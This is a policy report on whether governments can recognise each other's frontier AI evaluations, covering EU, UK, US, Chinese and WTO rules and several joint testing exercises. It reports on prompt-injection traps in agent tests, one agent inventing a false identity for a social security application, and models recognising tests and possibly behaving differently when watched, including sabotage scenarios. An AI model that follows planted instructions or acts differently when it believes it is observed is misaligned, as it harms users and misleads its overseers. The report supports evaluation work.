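UK law doesn't require frontier developers to submit their models for testing, so AISI depends on agreements with them. In May 2024 the UK government also announced that 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had publicly promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each company decides for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough.

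CSIS cites two scorecards that suggest such promises need checking. One, which tracks the 2024 commitments, gave Anthropic a B minus and other leading developers a C or worse. The other, the 2025 AI Safety Index, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. Both come from groups that campaign for stricter AI safety, but a government that accepted developers' results without seeing the tests would have little evidence to rebut the scorecards.

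China's requirement is closer to a pass-or-fail test, although it mainly concerns the content a model produces. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register and undergo a security assessment. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a method for the assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

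Another country could easily understand such a result but would learn little from it about whether the model could help make a weapon. Some Chinese experts want broader testing. Qiao and colleagues, whose writing group is mostly based in Beijing, recommend dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Their recommendation is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

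### Clauses that resemble equivalence

Article 39 of the AI Act at first appears to offer a route to recognition. It allows a testing or certification body in another country to do the work of an EU "notified body", an organisation that a European government has authorised to check products. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the foreign body must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This is mutual recognition of conformity assessment, as in the EU's 1998 agreement with the United States.

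However, Article 39 does not cover general-purpose models. Notified bodies check high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems and AI in medical devices, but they have no role in the separate chapter that sets out the duties for general-purpose models. Under Article 39, a foreign body could certify a medical device that contained a frontier model, but the certificate wouldn't show that the model's developer had met its systemic-risk duties. To use the same approach for frontier models, the EU would first have to give outside certifiers a formal role in assessing them.

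Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties, is more flexible. A developer that follows neither the Code of Practice nor a European standard can show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This is close to outcome equivalence, except that a company makes the request instead of a government. The developer could presumably submit a CAISI or AISI evaluation as part of its evidence. But the Commission would have no duty to accept it, and a favourable decision for one developer would not oblige it to accept the same institute's next report.

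SB 53 contains a true equivalence clause, but it covers incident reports, not evaluations. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal standard then meets California's reporting duty by complying with that standard. If it fails to comply, it violates California law. The office must revoke the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

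The clause works much like food equivalence. Guidance documents qualify, so it could also make a voluntary federal standard enforceable in California against any developer that chose to rely on it. Countries with voluntary testing could find that combination of voluntary standards and enforcement useful. But the clause applies only to federal standards, so a report to the EU's AI Office wouldn't count.

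Extending the clause to Europe would be difficult even though deadlines are easy to measure. CSIS reports that California normally allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

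The European reporting deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach that puts nobody in danger, while California's is shorter when lives are at immediate risk. An official comparing the two rules would have to decide whether faster reports of one kind of incident make up for slower reports of another. Comparing evaluations would raise the same problem, but without a common unit such as days. The two sides also define serious harm differently.

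### Does WTO law apply to a model?

The WTO's strong duty to accept equivalent measures doesn't help AI developers, because it comes from the SPS Agreement, which covers only certain risks to human, animal and plant health, mainly from food, pests and disease. The TBT Agreement covers goods in general but not services, so it could apply to a household robot with a frontier model inside. If an importing country required a test of the robot's model before sale, the exporting country could ask it to accept a test done in the exporting country, but the importing country would have wide discretion to refuse.

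Most people use frontier models over the internet. When the server running the model is in another country, this looks like a cross-border service, which would bring it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Two earlier disputes support that view, though neither involved AI. In a case that ended in 2005, the WTO treated online gambling offered from Antigua to American customers as a cross-border service. In 2009, its Appellate Body ruled that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings extended to electronic distribution.

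Open-weight models are harder to classify as goods or services. A person who downloads one receives a copy to keep, as with software on a disk, but no physical object crosses the border. If the developer charges nothing, governments could also dispute whether any trade has taken place. Since 1998, WTO members have discussed how to treat digital products, but they have not settled the question. The same model could therefore count as part of a good when it is built into a robot, as a service when it is offered on a website, and possibly as neither when it is downloaded for free.

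For services, Article VII of GATS permits recognition but doesn't require it. When a government authorises, licenses or certifies suppliers, it may take account of their education, their experience, the requirements they have met, or the licences and certificates they hold in another country. It can do this through an agreement or on its own. This wording suits accountants and engineers better than AI models, and it would more easily fit a system that licensed developers than one that approved each model.

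Recognition under Article VII comes with duties to other countries. If the UK and Japan licensed developers and agreed to accept each other's evaluations for licensing, they would have to notify the WTO and give other interested members, including China, an adequate opportunity to join or negotiate a comparable agreement. They could reject a country whose evaluations didn't meet their criteria, but they couldn't use recognition to discriminate between countries or disguise a trade restriction.

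Governments might argue that evaluations of weapons-related capabilities are a national security matter. GATS lets them withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests, but its security exception doesn't cover every decision a government justifies on security grounds. Enforcement would be weak in any case, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and a government that loses a dispute can usually block the ruling by appealing.

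Trade law currently applies to little in this area. American and British testing is voluntary, so foreign developers don't face a compulsory test that they could ask to replace with one from their own country. The EU's requirements are compulsory, but developers can meet them largely with tests they run or commission themselves, wherever they are based.

### What governments have promised each other

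Governments have promised compatible testing since at least May 2024. After a summit in Seoul that month, 27 countries and the EU said their AI institutes would work together on "interoperable safety testing guidelines", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The institutes' network completed its first guidance document more than two years later.

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" followed in September 2026. The Finnish president's page, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists the European Commission's president and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The call was still open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and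 India were not among them.

The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and to ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. But the signatories don't promise to pass testing laws or to accept one another's results. The request for access to trusted evaluation comes closest to recognition, since a country without testers would have to get its evaluations from someone else.

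The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes further on methods. Its signatories want common technical standards and evaluation tools to support their shared framework, and they see a role for the institutes' network in making results "more comparable and accessible". They also plan a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The repository could support mutual acceptance of data, but many results on biological and cyber weapons are likely to be too sensitive to publish.

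Signatories of the Paris Call commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A national authority could apparently recognise a foreign standard under this wording, but the declaration doesn't require the authority to consider one or explain how it would decide. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

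Governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies, with the list still being updated. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs named nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also listed nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

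Four of the nine countries (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) belong to the institutes' network in their own right. CAISI is outside the declaration because the United States did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Declaration and the White House accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the accord, so they have agreed to hire auditors but have not joined the common evaluation framework.

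Three days after the Paris meeting, two of its signatories, the United Kingdom and Norway, separately agreed to explore sharing best practice on testing and evaluation, and to seek more "interoperable" AI governance. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

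## Do different institutes get the same result from the same model?

Different institutes can get the same result, but in the published exercises they often didn't on the first attempt. Members of the institutes' international network have run several joint tests since November 2024. These tests are the closest thing AI has to the proficiency tests that product-testing laboratories take, but they are less strict, because the institutes discussed their methods during the tests and had no accepted score to compare their results with.

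### Three institutes and one open model

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public benchmarks that were already easy for such models because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing rather than the model, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

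One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the American one. Its error rate was nearly three times as high in Singapore's test as in the American one.

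The institutes then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two technical choices. One was output parsing, in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser that expects a bare number might mark "42 apples" as wrong. The other was the limit on how much text the model could produce while reasoning. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it reaches an answer. After the institutes corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

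A government that had received only Singapore's first figure would have had little reason to doubt it, because the number was plausible and the fault was in the software around the model.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes some questions whose answers aren't in the text. The institutes reported an F1 score, which penalises a model for including wrong material and for leaving out correct material. Singapore got 77.5, the UK 73.3 and the United States 82.7.

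This time the gap came from how the teams prompted the model. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave it only basic instructions, though Singapore also showed it four worked examples. The British figure may be closer to what a casual user would see, while the American one is a better measure of what the model can do. For a dangerous capability, the higher figure is usually more relevant, since a determined attacker will also work on the prompts.

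### How large is a disagreement?

Laboratories have a formula for deciding whether two results disagree:

E_n = |x1 - x2| / √(U1² + U2²)

Here x1 and x2 are the two results, and U1 and U2 are their 95% uncertainties. If E_n is 1 or less, the uncertainties are large enough to explain the difference between the results. A value above 1 indicates that the results disagree.

For example, the British and American results on SQuAD2.0 were 73.3 ± 0.4 and 82.7 ± 0.3. The gap is 9.4 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5, so E_n is about 19. The institutes didn't define their ± values. If these are standard errors, the 95% uncertainties are about twice as large and E_n is about 9. A laboratory with either figure would have to investigate. But the institutes used different prompts on purpose, so the calculation doesn't show that either of them tested badly.

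On the maths problems, the institutes were trying to get the same answer. After debugging, they described their results as "aligned", but the British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The uncertainties on those scores were ±0.6 and ±0.5, which gives an E_n of about 2, or about 1 if the ± values are standard errors. E_n can't be calculated for Singapore's score because Singapore published no uncertainty.

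The published uncertainties also seem too small to include the effect of prompting. The two reading scores would be compatible only if each institute had reported an uncertainty of nearly 7 points. Such a wide range would reflect the effect of elicitation more accurately, but it would make it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The institutes discussed reporting the spread of scores across different prompts, which would at least show a foreign government how much the choice of prompt affected the result.

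Another weakness of the agreement on maths is that Singapore corrected its score after seeing the others. Laboratories in a proficiency test normally submit their results before seeing anyone else's. If institutes look for bugs only when a score seems odd, they will miss bugs that produce the expected score. One remedy the institutes considered was to pre-register their methods by writing them down before testing.

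### Ten languages

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

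Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes mostly translated prompts and graded answers. Only Japan and Australia repeated part of the work, each in one language, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. The exercise is therefore better evidence about grading than about whether separate institutes get the same result.

An AI judge graded each answer, and then people graded it too. The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human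 grader thought it encouraged the user.

Better grading can't resolve differences between countries' laws. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that some prompts meant to be harmful were not. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada. A model that refused to reproduce the poem might pass the test in one country and be needlessly unhelpful in another. These legal differences matter less for weapons, because few governments would disagree about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent.

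### Grading what agents do

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members of the network took part, not including the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyber skills.

For the first strand, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Human graders judged that one model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once.

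Two AI judges graded the same work. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Errors of that size could change a conclusion. If human graders passed a model on 46% of tasks and a judge disagreed with them on 23% of all tasks, the judge's pass rate could in principle be anywhere from 23% to 69%.

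The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People failed the agent for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

Human graders were not a perfect standard either, because they sometimes disagreed about the same transcript, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Two institutes would need to settle such questions before they could rely on each other's pass rates.

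### Which settings changed the cyber results?

The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber strand. They gave two open models, labelled E and F, 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode, both public benchmarks. All three first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent. Each then varied different settings, so the results show which settings can change a score but not how closely the three agreed.

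The choice of benchmark mattered most, as both models did much worse on Cybench. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. The shorter summary swaps the two models, so a government that read only the summary could draw the opposite conclusion about each.

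In the pilot, prompting moved a score by more than nine points. The smaller effect here may be due to how little the prompts were changed. Cybench was also so hard that neither model may have had much ability for a better prompt to bring out. UK AISI warns that larger changes to the prompts might have affected the scores.

The same caution applies to the token budget. Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its budget on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it was mostly repeating unproductive work. A more capable model might use the extra tokens well, so a low limit could hide part of its ability. The network's later guidance cites British research in which larger budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks.

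Luck also affected the scores. Given ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F solved 45 of them on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task at every attempt. An institute that reports the average success rate will score it at 20%. One that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will score it at about 89%. Both scores are correct, but the second is probably more useful for judging the threat from a hacker who can keep trying.

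The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

### Two institutes, two test systems

The exercise most like a proficiency test came later and involved only South Korea and Singapore. Their institutes jointly designed office tasks, such as preparing a welcome email for a new employee without revealing a predecessor's passwords. Each institute then built its own system and tested the same three models.

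Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the first round, in which each model attempted each of 11 tasks ten times. The best model was fully correct and fully safe in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of Korea's. If the only uncertainty is chance variation between runs, E_n is about 3. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the software around the model. They still ranked the three models in the same order.

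The weakest model's similar scores in Singapore and Korea were misleading. It met 64% of the safety criteria in Singapore and 60% in Korea, but in Korea it usually failed before it could leak anything, so 82% of the criteria didn't apply. Korea's figure came from 47 judgements, compared with 293 for Singapore.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round in June 2026, with six tasks from each institute. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for correctness and safety.

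| Tasks | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. A rough calculation that treats every run as independent gives an E_n of about 1.3 for that pair and less than 0.3 for the others. The institutes again ranked the models in the same order on each set of tasks.

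However, this is a lenient test. Each figure comes from 60 runs or slightly fewer, so its 95% uncertainty is roughly 10 points either way, and only a large gap would count as a disagreement. On Korea's tasks, Singapore also left out four to eight runs per model that exceeded a length limit. Counting them as failures would lower its figures by one to about three points.

It is also unclear why the results were closer than in the first round, because the institutes had both improved the tasks and changed the mix of models. Both institutes used the same AI judge, so a mistake by the judge could affect both sets of results without creating a gap between them. In the first round, people who checked a sample of runs disagreed with the judge on 18% of safety judgements at each institute.

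Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on independently built systems, even when the institutes try to align them. Some differences between the systems were deliberate. In Singapore's system the agent and a simulated user took turns, while in Korea's the agent had to decide to ask the user a question. A company could reasonably choose either design.

None of these exercises tested whether a leading model could help someone make a weapon, and the three network exercises used mostly public benchmarks and open models. The American and British institutes have tested some unreleased models together, but the network has not published a comparison of dangerous-capability evaluations that different institutes ran separately on the same frontier model. Work on biology is at an earlier stage. NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes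 a working group that compares published evaluation methods in high-level discussions that leave out operational detail. Such a group can find differences between methods but can't measure how much those differences change the results.

### What the institutes agree on

The network published eight points of agreement in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members agree that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, which should determine whether evaluators test a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check their work, for example by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also consider other languages and cultures, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

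These points would have prevented some of the problems in the joint tests, but they are general. NIST (2026), the US agency that houses CAISI, calls the consensus "preliminary".

The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short
- which information they should share
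- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it

The first question matters a great deal for recognition, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

*Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), the guidance that followed in July, is more specific. It distinguishes how a model produces answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should always be the same if results are to be comparable. Prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

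Evaluators should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep adjusting the prompt until it suited those particular questions, and the score would be too high. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for refinement and keeping the rest for the final test. A foreign institute could use good records to check that the two sets were kept separate, without repeating the test.

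Even with identical prompts, two institutes may not be testing the same system. Companies that host an open model can run it in a compressed form or limit how much text it can read, and either can reduce its abilities. Under the guidance, evaluators should record who hosted the model, compare early results with the developer's own scores and investigate large differences. This comparison could catch a fault like Singapore's, but it could also push every institute's results towards the developer's scores, much as Boeing's account influenced the reviews of the 737 MAX.

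The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, and mostly tests of capability. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, assessments that need subject experts, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or how to interpret results. A government that wanted to know whether a model made a biological attack more likely would need much of what the guidance leaves out. It also mostly excludes agents, although AISI says the network will give them particular attention next.

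### When a model recognises the test

Institutes may agree on a model's results in a joint test even if the model behaves differently in real use. In the 2025 agent exercise, one agent followed an instruction to invent a false identity and apply for a US social security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. The agent failed the test, but it might have refused if it had thought the request was real. A model that recognises a test can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

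Korea and Singapore tried to make their later tasks more convincing by replacing obviously invented details, such as the email address bob@example.com, and basing their tools on widely used software. Baek and colleagues found that some agents still behaved as if they were in a simulation.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models remark on being tested. It placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it could reason before answering. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

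The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The lower figures for Opus 4.5 don't show that it recognised tests less often, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators also need to see a model's full reasoning to find every mention of being tested. AISI had that access for the three Anthropic models in the study but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

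More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize, but only up to a point. The researchers copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and asked the models to tell simulated sessions from real ones. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sabotage scenarios were easier to identify as tests, partly because the tasks were unusual. Many dangerous-capability evaluations probably have the same problem, since a request for help with a weapon is suspicious however realistic the setting.

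If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a particular test, repeating that test in more countries won't solve the problem, because every institute will report that the model is safe. Separately built tests, like those in Korea and Singapore, are harder to compare but offer some protection. A model that recognises one may not recognise the other, and the institutes would then have a reason to investigate why their results differ.

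## Is there a common level of protection for dangerous capabilities?

There is no common level of protection for dangerous capabilities yet. A food authority can set a numerical limit, such as 0.01 bacteria per gram, for exporters to meet. The main laws on frontier models define harms that governments want to prevent, but they don't set a maximum acceptable likelihood that a model will cause them.

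### What American law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. CSIS treats the 50-person threshold as a number of deaths, but serious injuries also count toward it, even if nobody dies.

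The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act in 2026, has the same two figures and three roles. It adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. If a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of equipment and wiped $5 billion off a company's market value, only the $200 million would count as property damage.

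The figures partly reflect political bargaining. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the first figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Even so, several states have settled on 50, which suggests that legislatures can agree on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

Jurisdictions have not agreed on how probable serious harm from a frontier model can be before the risk is unacceptable. One official might consider a risk "material" at one chance in 100 and another at one in 10,000. The laws don't settle the matter, and they leave developers to define and publish their own capability thresholds. A sausage exporter would have a similar problem if it knew only that a country wanted to avoid outbreaks of more than 50 cases, because it still wouldn't know how thoroughly to cook the sausages.

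### The EU lets developers choose

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires developers to always assess four risks. Three resemble those on the American list: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that fail. A developer that signs the Code promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

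The Code doesn't fix the tiers or the size of the margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch. Developers can also express risk differently. One might estimate a probability and the damage in euros, while another calls the risk "moderate". A foreign government couldn't tell from these two statements which model was safer.

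### Thresholds that developers set

Developers' own thresholds are more specific than the laws, but the risks they cover vary by developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar categories and adds harmful manipulation.

A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when a person gives it only a general goal.

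Doubtful cases are hard to classify even with a clear definition. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. Six months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work. The two companies were judging different capabilities, but a government that received either conclusion would need to know how the company's evaluators had handled uncertainty.

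The thresholds also change often. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while a model meets the new one only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that greatly helped such a team without being able to replace the specialists might cross only the old threshold.

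### One model, several classifications

The table applies three sets of definitions to made-up models.

| What the model can do | California and New York | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a skilled hacker attack power grids, but not attack one alone | Outside the cyberattack clause | Covered as cyber offence | Below "Critical" |
| Manipulate millions of voters, but not help with weapons or hacking | Not covered | Covered as harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category |
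| Copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down | Covered if it could cause enough harm | Covered as loss of control | A research category, not a tracked one |

The hacking model is the most awkward case, because all three sets of rules cover cyberattacks but under different conditions. The American laws cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. An attack directed by the hacker would apparently fall outside the cyberattack clause even if it caused $2 billion in damage. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold also requires a model to work largely alone, although the hacking model might still reach the lower "High" threshold. The EU's Code covers any model that makes large, sophisticated attacks significantly easier.

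An institute that used California's definition could therefore correctly report that the model posed no catastrophic cyber risk. If the EU's AI Office accepted that conclusion, it would miss a risk that the Code requires developers to assess.

### Harm that nobody can count

Inspectors can count the bacteria on a carcass, and contaminated food makes people ill often enough for scientists to check how well these counts predict illness. There is no publicly known case of an AI model enabling a biological attack with mass casualties, so evaluators can't check their tests against real attacks in the same way.

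Waiting for evidence would take too long. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a given model contributes to a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher, it would need about 3,000 model-years without such a catastrophe. With 18 models in use, roughly the number that CSIS counted above the EU's threshold, that would take about 166 years, and developers replace their models far more often than that.

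Evaluators therefore measure an earlier step in the chain of events. A high score on a virology test, for example, suggests that a model could help a novice, who might then make a dangerous virus and release it. Two countries can agree on the score and still disagree about every later step. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. However, UK AISI reports that the institutes' network has not agreed that evaluations must rest on this kind of reasoning.

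### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model's knowledge helps novices succeed in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured capability and not safeguards.

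The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Models at the time already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so one might have expected a much larger effect from their scores alone. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it.

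Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions, and they can spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question, which novices often can't do. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

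But the AI group did make more progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

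The trial can't show that current models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those available now, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. By the time the paper appeared, six months after the trial ended, developers had released newer models. A regulator that required a similar trial for every release would usually get its answer too late.

### What could evaluators compare?

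Governments could choose from at least four objective bases of comparison. The cheapest would be a shared set of reference tasks. Every institute would give the model the same problems and grade the answers by the same rules, so differences would be easy to find. But the tasks could leak into training data, and models would eventually solve them all. The tasks also measure only the start of the chain, as the novice trial shows.

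Governments could instead compare uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one. This measures potential harm more directly and could be used to compare different safeguards. One country might require a model to refuse dangerous questions, while another might allow answers but require the developer to monitor users and close suspicious accounts. Counting refusals would favour the first system. It would be fairer to compare how far people got when they tried to misuse the model under each system. However, even an uplift trial has to use a stand-in for the real task, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon.

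A third option is to compare new models with a common anchor, an older model that every institute has tested. Suppose one institute scores the anchor at 40% and a new model at 52%, while another scores them at 25% and 33%. The new model's scores are 19 points apart, but both institutes find it about 1.3 times as successful as the anchor. They would have to agree in advance to compare ratios, because the gains in points differ (12 and 8).

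The EU's Code uses a version of this idea to exempt models from outside evaluation if they resemble a safe one. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error", and the developer knows of no other reason to expect materially greater risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own. Governments would need reference models that every institute could examine, and open-weight models would be the easiest to share.

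Anchors can hide gradual change. If each new model is 3% more capable than the last and then becomes the next anchor, the tenth will be about 34% more capable than the original. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a full risk assessment of each reference model. But models that were on the market before the Code was published can qualify without that assessment if there is no reason to think they are unsafe.

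Institutes could compare only whether each model falls above or below a threshold, not its exact score. That is close to what a regulator needs, and small differences between scores wouldn't matter for models far from the threshold. It would work only if the institutes used the same threshold, and they would probably disagree most about models near it.

### How close is close enough?

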